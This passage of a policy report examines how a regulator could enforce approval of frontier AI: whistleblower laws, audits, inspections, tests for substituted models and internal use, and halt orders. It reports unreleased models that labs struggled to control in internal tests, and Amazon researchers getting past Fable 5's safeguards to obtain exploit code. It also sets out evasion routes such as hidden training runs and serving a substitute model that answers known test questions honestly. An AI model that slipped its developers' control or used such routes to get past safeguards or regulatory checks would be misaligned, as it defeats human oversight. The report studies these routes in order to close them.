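| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Reporting channel since November 2025, protection since August 2026 | Breaches of the AI Act | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill before Congress | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or a substantial danger | None |
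| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House | Breaches of export controls | 10 to 30 per cent of the fine collected |

SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate, and the developer may not use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An electrician or purchasing clerk, who might be the first to notice a secret cluster, is not covered, but California's general labour law still protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law to a public agency.

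The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, runs an encrypted online channel for informants. They can write in any official EU language, remain anonymous and answer follow-up questions. The Whistleblower Directive protects contractors, job applicants and suppliers' staff as well as employees. But most frontier developers employ their engineers in the United States, and European courts can do little for someone dismissed there.

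Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with five co-sponsors from both parties. In an analysis of the same name, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) supported the bill and compared it with best practice. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress or a manager with authority to act. An employee who suffered retaliation would have to show only that the report contributed to it. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay.

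Gitau and colleagues also found gaps in the bill. It leaves out researchers at outside organisations that test a developer's models without a direct contract. It also does not cover breaches of state law, so someone reporting a violation of SB 53 would need to rely on the clause on substantial danger. That clause also requires the employer to have failed to "appropriately respond", so a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. An approval regime created by Congress would avoid the state-law problem, because training without permission would then breach federal law.

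The bill was still waiting for a vote when Gitau and colleagues wrote in July 2026. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one of the federal AI bills it followed as enacted, a law on intimate images published without consent. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act faces the same deadline. The Senate passed it without objection on 20 May, and its last entry on Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker, shows the House receiving it the next day. A House committee had already approved a companion bill in April. The Act would pay people who report chip smuggling, but not those who report illegal training runs. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training.

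### Paying for information

The chip bill copies a programme that Congress created in 2010 and that is run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. If a person's original information leads to sanctions above $1 million, the SEC pays that person 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. Scher puts total payments at more than $2 billion. In the 2024 financial year the SEC awarded about $255 million to 47 people.

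Payments alone do not show that rewards prompt reports that people would not have made anyway. Better evidence comes from the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, who in 2010 examined how 216 large American corporate frauds came to light. In health care, where an older law already paid informants a share of the government's recoveries, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but the gap is large.

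Under the chip bill in the Congressional Record (2026), an informant could report anonymously, through a lawyer if they wished, although the Commerce Department could require a name before paying a reward. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. Foreign citizens could also claim rewards, which matters for smuggling that takes place mostly abroad.

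An approval regime would need to change two of these features. A large training run can take as little as a month, so a 60-day review could end after the model was finished. A regulator would need to assess reports about training within days.

The reward also depends on the size of the fine. If the largest fine were $1 million, as it is under SB 53, an informant would get at most $300,000, which may be far less than the shares a senior engineer could lose. Fines of $1 million a day, as in S. 5616, would reach $90 million over a 90-day run, and the informant would get between $9 million and $27 million. But a reward based on a daily fine grows while the informant waits. The chip bill lists timeliness among the factors that set the award, and a reward programme for reports of secret training could go further and pay the highest share for reports that arrive before a run finishes.

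### Silence, retaliation and false reports

Developers can discourage reports through contracts. In May 2024, journalists revealed that under OpenAI's exit papers, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they didn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, argues that such agreements deter staff from approaching the government.

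Grassley's bill would stop an employer from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report. Gitau and colleagues want it to forbid companies from discouraging reports, as an SEC rule already does. The difference matters because an engineer who reads a threatening clause may never test it in court. In 2024 the SEC fined a unit of the bank JPMorgan $18 million for agreements that barred clients from contacting the SEC on their own initiative. The SEC did not have to show that any particular client had stayed silent.

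Retaliation is common even where it is illegal. In Dyck, Morse and Zingales's sample, 82 per cent of the named employees who exposed a fraud were dismissed, left under pressure or had their duties substantially changed. Double back pay would not replace unvested shares, and American courts have not settled whether employees can recover them. Foreign engineers who lose their jobs may also lose their visas, a risk the bill does not address.

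Rewards attract bad reports as well as good ones. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Excluding those two people's tips, it made one award for roughly every 230 tips, although awards come years after the tips that earn them. The chip bill would require informants to swear to their information under penalty of perjury before receiving an award. It would also let the department ban people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible, and would deny protection to anyone who knowingly lies. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch than the SEC, but a rival developer would have an obvious motive to trigger an inspection. The regulator should therefore respond to an unsupported tip by checking records before it stops anyone's work.

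### Following the money

Investigators can test a tip by comparing what a company paid for chips, cloud computing and electricity with the computing it declared. Rahman estimates that a hidden run on the scale of Llama 3.1, spread over small sites, would need about $441 million of hardware, and considers spending of that size by a private company in a market economy easy to detect. Tax filings, loan documents and bank reports would contain traces of it. Scher adds that unexplained hiring or chip rental can point to a secret project.

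A large developer can hide an illegal run much more easily among its ordinary spending. Renting chips for 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $140 million, which is 1.4 per cent of a $10 billion computing budget. A developer that already owns the chips pays little extra beyond electricity, which costs about $6 million for a 45 MW site running for 90 days at $60 per megawatt-hour. Financial accounts are therefore good evidence against a company that should not have a large cluster, but weak evidence about how a known developer uses one.

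### What an audit would check

For known developers, the regulator needs records of the computing itself. A routine audit could go as follows.

1. The firm logs every job above a modest size, including the chips used, start and end times, model size, amount of training data and the manager who approved it.
2. The auditor adds up the logged chip-hours and compares them with the chip register and power readings.
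3. The auditor picks jobs at random and asks for the code, settings and saved copies of the model behind each one.
4. The auditor interviews engineers individually about those jobs.
5. The auditor sends any large block of unexplained chip time to the regulator, which can demand an explanation or inspect the site.

The law should make it an offence to falsify records or fail to keep them, so that a violator cannot avoid punishment by deleting the log. Scher also suggests requiring at least five employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that no forbidden work is under way. If signing a false statement carried personal penalties, a firm doing forbidden work would have to find at least five people willing to take that risk.

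Reading all of a developer's code would take a great many auditors. Scher proposes that an AI system screen it and report only findings relevant to compliance, which would also protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the firm had submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the screening system into approving a forbidden program.

The European Commission has had some of these powers since August 2026. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, appoint independent experts and test a model directly, with access to its source code if necessary. The AI Act's articles on such models do not provide for surprise visits to data centres.

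### Auditors who depend on their clients

In the United States, outside audits depend on developers' promises. The six companies in the September 2026 accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A draft House bill from June would have gone further, requiring audits twice a year at developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, CBS News reported that OpenAI supported making independent audits mandatory.

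An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Economists worked with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to test how much this matters. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when the true share was 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a violating plant as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution.

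An AI regulator could copy all three changes and pay for them with a levy on developers. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can audit a frontier developer and many of their staff have worked for one. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts both rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act uses government evaluators. The US nuclear regulator also uses government staff, and has had full-time resident inspectors at every power plant since 1978. Residents learn what normal operation looks like, but they can also grow close to the people they watch, so the regulator rotates them.

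### Unannounced visits

A challenge inspection takes place at short notice at a site suspected of a violation. Rahman cites as a precedent the inspections under New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. The treaty allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year, and together they carried out 328 in nine years, close to the maximum, before the pandemic halted inspections in March 2020. Inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Rahman wrongly says that the two countries made 18 inspections a year from 2011 to 2022.

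Inspectors named the base to visit only after landing in the country, and the host then had to keep the missiles at that base from leaving. At the base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. Two rivals with good reason to distrust each other accepted this for years, which is evidence that a country can allow intrusive inspections and still keep secrets.

New START inspections differ from inspections of AI companies in several ways. New START inspectors visited declared bases, so these were not strictly challenge inspections. They counted large objects that nobody could remove in an afternoon, whereas a data centre operator can stop a training run in seconds and send a two-terabyte copy of a model over a fast connection in under three minutes. Each country also accepted inspections so that it could inspect the other. A company gets nothing comparable in return, although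 a court can compel it to admit inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closer legal precedent. It lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection at any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher points out that no country has ever used this power. A mistaken accusation is embarrassing between governments, but a domestic regulator that inspects all developers regularly has much less of this problem.

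An American regulator would probably need a warrant if a company refused entry. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors need one, but that judges could issue it based on a neutral inspection plan, without evidence of a particular offence. Inspectors could therefore choose data centres to visit at random. Before a visit, they should secure any records the firm does not control, such as meter readings and cloud bills. On arrival, they should copy the job logs first.

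Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private evaders and challenge inspections as moderately effective. These ratings are his own judgements, but their order makes sense because inspectors need someone to tell them which sites to inspect.

### What would prove an illegal run

To prove undeclared training, the regulator has to show that the run exceeded the threshold, that the firm carried it out and that nobody had approved it. The last part is simple, since the regulator has its own list of approvals. The size of the run is harder. Suppose inspectors find a saved model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active for each token. The file reveals N in the formula C = 6ND but not D, the amount of training data. If the training log records 45 trillion tokens, then

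C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

A run of that size needs about 75 million H100-hours at 40 per cent efficiency. If the job records show roughly that many, a defence lawyer would have to explain away two separate sources for the same figure. Without the log, the firm could claim that it trained the model on much less data.

Saved copies from different stages of training help to show when the run took place and that it happened on the machines under investigation, since a finished model alone might have come from elsewhere. Messages and testimony connect the run to the managers who ordered it, and for a criminal charge they may be the only proof of what those managers knew. Scher observes that research produces written records because engineers need notes on what they have tried. A violator that forbids notes slows its own work.

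### Whether regulators have the people

The number of inspections need not be large. The pooled power test would produce about 37 false alarms a year across 100 sites. If five inspectors spent two weeks on each alarm, the work would occupy about eight people full time. Resident teams of five at ten developers would add 50 people. It would be hard to recruit inspectors who can read a frontier developer's training code and recognise what is missing from it, because developers pay such people many times a government salary.

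The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also worked on research, innovation policy and international affairs. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had more than 100 technical staff that year. It has strong expertise but little legal power, and developers give it access by agreement.

The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is weaker. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November, ABC News described the centre as tiny and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). A House committee had advanced a bill in June to establish the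 centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

The US AI testing agency's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informant whose employer has friends in government would want to know who else will read the report before deciding whether to name the employer.

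California has a similar shortage of expertise. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that the state will have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and assess developers. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices and relies on public bodies to check their claims, so those bodies need staff who can understand what developers tell them.

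## Detecting unapproved release and hidden internal use

Rivals, journalists and customers examine a new AI product within hours of its launch, which helps a regulator with few inspectors detect public violations. They see much less of private sales, altered versions of approved models and internal use.

### Public products and China's filing system

A regulator mainly needs a list of approved products that people can check to catch an unapproved public one. China has run such a system since August 2023. A company whose public generative AI service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The company submits a self-assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Under the technical standard, there should be at least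 10,000 keywords and 2,000 questions. At least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable.

China's list of filed generative AI services had 302 entries at the end of 2024. It reached 988 by 30 June 2026, according to TMTPost's report on the June filing totals (钛媒体, 2026), and 1,245 by 31 October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (国家网信办, 2026). Another 955 applications had completed a simpler registration with local offices because they use models already filed by others. Every live application must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, so users and app stores can check for a missing number without a technical test.

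Enforcement has relied more on removal than on heavy punishment. Apple took more than 100 AI apps off its Chinese store shortly before the rules took effect. In 2024 officials in Chongqing ordered a local company to stop offering a ChatGPT-based website that had not gone through the assessment and filing. In April 2025 the national regulator began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, whose targets included unfiled services. By June it had acted against more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and AI agents. That total also includes products with other faults, such as tools for making fake nude images, so it does not show how many services had skipped the filing.

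China's system is a weaker precedent for the other violations. Its tests mostly concern forbidden content, and its rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. The public list also seems to record few updates. The regulator announced only one change to an existing filing for September and October 2026, although companies often update their models every few months.

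### Access sold to selected customers

A developer can avoid publicity by selling an unapproved model to a few banks or drug companies under confidentiality agreements. The evidence then consists of contracts, invoices and the customers' own records. A law could require business customers to ask for an approval number before they buy, and penalise those that knowingly buy without one. This would make secret sales riskier, because a large bank has little reason to break the law for its supplier.

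The definition of release matters more here than the method of detection. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A firm could describe paying customers as testers and claim the exclusion. The definition in U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 had no such exclusion, so it could have covered genuine outside testers too. A better rule might exempt a limited number of named testers who pay nothing and do not use the model's output in their business.

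### Open weights

Publishing a model's parameters is as visible as launching a product, but the regulator cannot reverse it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters is an 800-gigabyte file, which takes under two hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. A compressed version fits on one server with eight H100s. Anyone with the file can run the model offline, so an order to the developer does not affect copies already downloaded.

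The regulator can still punish the publisher and have hosting sites remove the file, but removal achieves little by itself. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving researchers access to its LLaMA models, somebody posted the parameters on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests to hosting sites, but copies kept circulating.

Removing an unapproved model from hosting sites makes it harder to find for people with little skill or patience. A site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, but compressing or fine-tuning the model changes the hash, so the site would also have to compare parameters for signs of common origin. Checking before publication would do more good. Few people upload files of several hundred gigabytes, so a large site could hold each one until the uploader supplied an approval number. File-sharing networks have no operator to perform that check, and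 a foreign developer may be free to publish under its own country's law.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A firm that gets approval for one model and serves another is harder to catch, because the product has a valid approval number. Carmakers have faced a similar rule for decades. An American regulator tests a sample car's exhaust before allowing sales, and every car sold is supposed to match the sample.

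From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on laboratory rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid less than $100,000 for the work. Two Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory exceeded the legal limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

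The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars in 2015 and still found too much pollution. Both the regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then declined to approve the company's next diesel models until it explained the difference. Volkswagen admitted the deception that September because it needed those approvals, which fits Carpenter and Ezell's argument about why drug companies comply.

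An AI provider can cheat in the same way. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that recognises known test questions, answers them with the genuine model and sends everything else to a substitute. The remedy is also similar. A regulator should send ordinary-looking questions from accounts that the provider cannot connect with it. But AI testers are at a disadvantage because the provider keeps the model on its own servers and can treat every customer differently, whereas the West Virginia researchers had the car in their possession.

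Outside testers also risk breaking their contracts. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that six had terms that restrict benchmarking or may discourage independent evaluation. They propose legal protection for testing in the public interest. They also found that none of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model being served is the one in the company's safety documents. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but outsiders have to trust the company that those labels are accurate.

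### Hashes and secure hardware

The most direct check is to compare the deployed model with the approved one. When the regulator approves a model, it records a hash of the parameters. Later, the server that runs the model for customers computes a hash of the parameters in its memory, and the regulator compares the two hashes.

A dishonest firm could hash the approved file and serve a different one, so the regulator needs assurance that the hash comes from the model in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a secure area of the processor compute the hash during evaluation and again during deployment, and that the hash also cover the code that runs the model. In 2025 they estimated that this was one to four years away, and they were unsure whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

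Even when the hash matches, a provider can have changed the model's behaviour by rewriting its standing instructions, removing a safety filter or connecting it to new tools, none of which alters the parameters. Conversely, a provider might lawfully compress a model to save money, and the hash would then no longer match. The approval would therefore have to list the permitted versions and the surrounding software. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that a new review should follow a gain in capability, a measurable shift in behaviour or a change to certain components.

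In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) extend the secure-hardware approach to an agent's actions. They built a test environment that records each action and whether it complied with the rules, then signs the record. Regulators can check the record without seeing the model's parameters.

### Statistical tests of the answers

If the provider does not cooperate, the regulator has to judge from the model's answers. This is difficult because language models choose words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. Honest providers also use different settings, which can change the answers too.

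*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed for this problem. The tester needs a copy of the approved model. For each answer that the service returns, the tester calculates how improbable the words are according to that copy and compares the result with what the copy would normally produce:

score = (surprise measured − surprise expected) ÷ standard deviation.

A provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together. The tester therefore adjusts the assumed randomness until the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. A different model tends to produce more of these outliers. The tester sets the alarm threshold by running the approved model under 16 to 19 sets of lawful settings.

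With 200 questions per test, the highest false-alarm rate across 26 honest services was 6.9 per cent. The researchers measured detection by mixing in answers from other models. The table shows how often the test detected them when the prompts were typical user requests.

| Approved model | Secret substitute | 5% of answers swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
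| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another company's servers | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's servers | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a relative | 95% | 100% | 100% |

A test costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes of computing, so a regulator could run one every day. At the worst false-alarm rate, an honest service would trigger about 25 alarms a year. Requiring alarms on two consecutive days would reduce that to fewer than two, if the tests are independent. A swap with a 69 per cent chance of detection per test would still produce two consecutive alarms after about three and a half days on average.

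The near-total failure with the older Qwen release is more worrying for a regulator than for a customer. Customers mainly fear a cheap substitute, which is usually quite different from the model they are paying for. A firm evading an approval rule would more likely serve a further-trained version of the approved model, and closely related models are the hardest to tell apart. The experiment tested substitution only up to 25 per cent, while an evading firm might replace the model entirely.

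Simpler tests do worse. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of a compressed version of the same model, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name is also unreliable, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one.

Regulators could detect far smaller changes if they required providers to return the model's probabilities for each word. With these, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 did not return them. The tracking method compares readings taken at two times, so the regulator could take the first at approval and would not need to keep a copy of the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses the same two stages and focuses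 on making the repeated check use fewer tokens. Either method can reveal a change, but the regulator then has to find out whether it needed approval.

### Repeating the calculation

With access to the firm's records, the regulator can recompute past answers instead of relying on statistics alone. It takes questions from the logs, runs the approved model on them using a computer it trusts, and compares the results with the logged answers. Answers the regulator collected through its own anonymous accounts would make good samples because the firm cannot alter them afterwards.

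Small rounding differences between machines complicate the comparison. *DiFR* (2025) handles them by scoring each word against a trusted copy that uses the same settings and source of random numbers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) aims for results that match to the last digit, which would prevent anyone from dismissing a discrepancy as rounding error. Most of what affects the rounding, such as the hardware, the software version and the division of the model among chips, stays fixed while a service runs, but the number of requests that a server processes together keeps changing, so the checker has to account for it.

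Cryptographic proof would let anyone check an answer without trusting the provider or the chipmaker. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) offers such proofs for commercial services, but its default settings accept an answer even if the provider replaced just under half of the words. At those settings, a regulator could rule out that the provider had replaced the whole answer, but not that it had replaced part of it.

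### Why internal use is so hard to see

None of these tests works if the regulator cannot query the model. When a model is used only internally, the regulator may not even know it exists. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a public product generates user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, while internal use does not.

Developers have strong reasons to use their best models before release. Kwon and Casper describe internal versions that obey any request and may have permission to change code or start training runs. These models then help build their successors. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration.

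In late 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen sources, the companies had struggled to control these models in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases.

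Some unreleased models became known partly through their effects. Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, that an unreleased version of Claude had helped produce. Mills also attributes some of the industry's most serious security incidents to unreleased models. A firm that wanted to hide a model could avoid publishing the model's results, but it would have less control over whether an accident revealed it.

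Internal use also needs surprisingly few chips. At two operations per parameter, generating one token takes 8 × 10^11 operations for a model with 400 billion active parameters. Suppose 1,000 copies each generate 50 tokens a second, and the chips work at 10 per cent of their maximum speed, since generating text uses them less fully than training does. Then

number of H100s = (1,000 × 50 × 8 × 10^11) ÷ 10^14 = 400.

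That is just over 1 per cent of the 32,000 chips that trained the model in the earlier example. The chips serving the model would use about 0.6 MW, which would not stand out from the ordinary load of a large data centre. Even a sensor that identified the activity as serving could not distinguish customers from employees.

The regulator could try to find internal use by subtraction:

internal use = all serving − serving for customers − declared tests.

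Customer bills give the second figure, and job logs should give the others. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that issue signed receipts for their work. A regulator could add up these receipts to establish what a set of chips had not done. Without reliable receipts, a 1 per cent error in the accounts could hide all 400 chips.

Access records may be more useful, because staff have to load the model from somewhere. A law could require developers to keep each frontier model in controlled storage and log every copy, every user and every permission it receives. Auditors could compare those logs with engineers' accounts and the history of the firm's code. An employee's report may still be the most likely way to uncover a copy that was never logged.

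### What the law requires firms to disclose

Lawmakers disagree about whether internal use should count as deployment. S. 5616 covered only access outside the developer's custody. According to Reason, the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers both internal and external deployment and would forbid anyone to develop or possess a system with certain traits, such as the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), describes a new federal agency that would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence.

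Laws already enacted require some disclosure but not permission. Kwon and Casper compared them with S. 2938, the Senate bill for a federal evaluation programme.

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, once the firm puts a system into service for its own use | A general safety framework and serious incidents; a detailed model report is due only on sale |
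| California's SB 53 | Yes, through separate duties | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, and critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, through similar duties | Similar summaries, and incidents within 72 hours |
| S. 2938 (bill) | No enforcement before outside release | Code, data and parameters if the government asks |

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a term the law does not define. These duties would probably cover models like those Mills described. But the state would receive the developer's conclusions without the test data behind them, and Kwon and Casper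 found no independent way to check those conclusions.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. California may soon go further with two bills introduced on 7 December, which Mowshowitz (2026) analyses in *RTFB*. AB 1 would place evaluators inside developers and lower the state's threshold to 10^25 FLOP. SB 27 would make developers wait before using a new model for AI research, and would limit the share of their computing used for such research. A waiting period is easier to enforce than a judgement about risk, because a log entry showing such use during that period is evidence of a violation.

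### Objections to regulating internal use

A model used only inside a company can harm people outside it. An agent with internet access can do so without being on sale, thieves can steal the model's parameters, and flaws the model introduces can pass into the products it helps to build. Some critics would leave internal use alone because a company pays for damage to its own systems and strangers face the risk only after release. That argument would be convincing if the effects of internal models stayed inside the company.

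A more practical objection is that nobody can separate using a model from studying it. Developers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so banning all use before approval would prevent the tests that approval depends on. Engineers also change internal models continually, so there may be no finished version to submit. A regulator could avoid much of this by restricting what a model is allowed to do instead of controlling every use. Staff could test a new model in an isolated environment, but would need approval before letting it edit the company's working code or launch training runs. Further training would require a new review only if it exceeded a stated limit. Some research would still be hard to classify, and safety researchers would sometimes have to wait for approval.

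Critics also argue that such a rule would burden honest firms while dishonest ones ignored it. This is a serious problem because internal use requires so few chips. The rule would be more effective at a large company, where breaking it would require hundreds of engineers to use the model without leaving records or complaining. It might do little against a small team that kept one copy to itself. But requiring approval only at release encourages firms to keep their most capable models internal, where the regulator can see least of what they do.

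A badly drafted rule could forbid far more than intended. Reason argues that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw systems already in use, because its sponsors say that today's models can automate research. This is a fair criticism of the bill's definition. A narrower law could cover internal use above a compute threshold and list the permissions that need approval, which would give firms a clearer rule and prosecutors a simpler case.

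## Orders to halt or withdraw a model

A regulator with evidence of an unapproved or dangerous model still has to stop people from using it or training it further. In June 2026 the US government took two frontier models off the market in a single evening, although it had no approval law to rely on.

### From suspicion to a stopped model

Under an approval law, a regulator would normally go through five steps.

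1. Demand for information: the regulator requires the firm to hand over job logs, test results and saved copies of the model by a fixed date, and forbids it to delete anything.
2. Preliminary finding: the regulator tells the firm in writing which rule it seems to have broken, or what danger the tests revealed, and gives it time to answer.
3. Order: the regulator names the model, lists what the firm must stop doing and sets a deadline.
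4. Appeal: the firm asks a court to cancel the order, and can ask the court to suspend it in the meantime.
5. Compliance: the developer and its cloud hosts cut off access, and the regulator checks that they have done so.

In an emergency, the regulator would issue the order first and hear the firm afterwards. A rough test of whether it should do so is

p × H > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H is the harm the order would prevent during the time a hearing takes, and C is the cost of withdrawing a safe model for that time. If a needless withdrawal would cost $100 million and the danger amounts to $10 billion, the regulator should act first whenever p is above about 1 per cent. But H includes only harm that the order would actually prevent. If users can get the same dangerous help from other models, H is close to zero and there is little reason to skip the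 hearing.

An order to halt or withdraw a model should name the companies hosting it as well as the developer, because those companies can cut off the model if the developer refuses. A developer that runs the model in its own data centres has no outside host, so the regulator would need a court order and, as a last resort, an electricity company to disconnect the site.

An order to halt a training run should require the firm to keep the latest saved copy of the model in sealed storage as evidence. The regulator can then check compliance using the same power meters, anonymous test accounts and access logs that help it detect violations. However, no order can retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded.

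### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 case

On 9 June 2026, the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to the think tank CEPA, American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' findings. Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and failed, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington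 made a frontier AI model disappear*.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites a copy seen by Bloomberg. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, including some of Anthropic's staff. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

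Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's export control bureau confidentially tell a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described extending export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented.

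The letter relied on two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The regulation 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 covers exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and the statute 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in those countries might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain which military uses he meant, or why a rule aimed at certain countries justified a ban on all foreigners.

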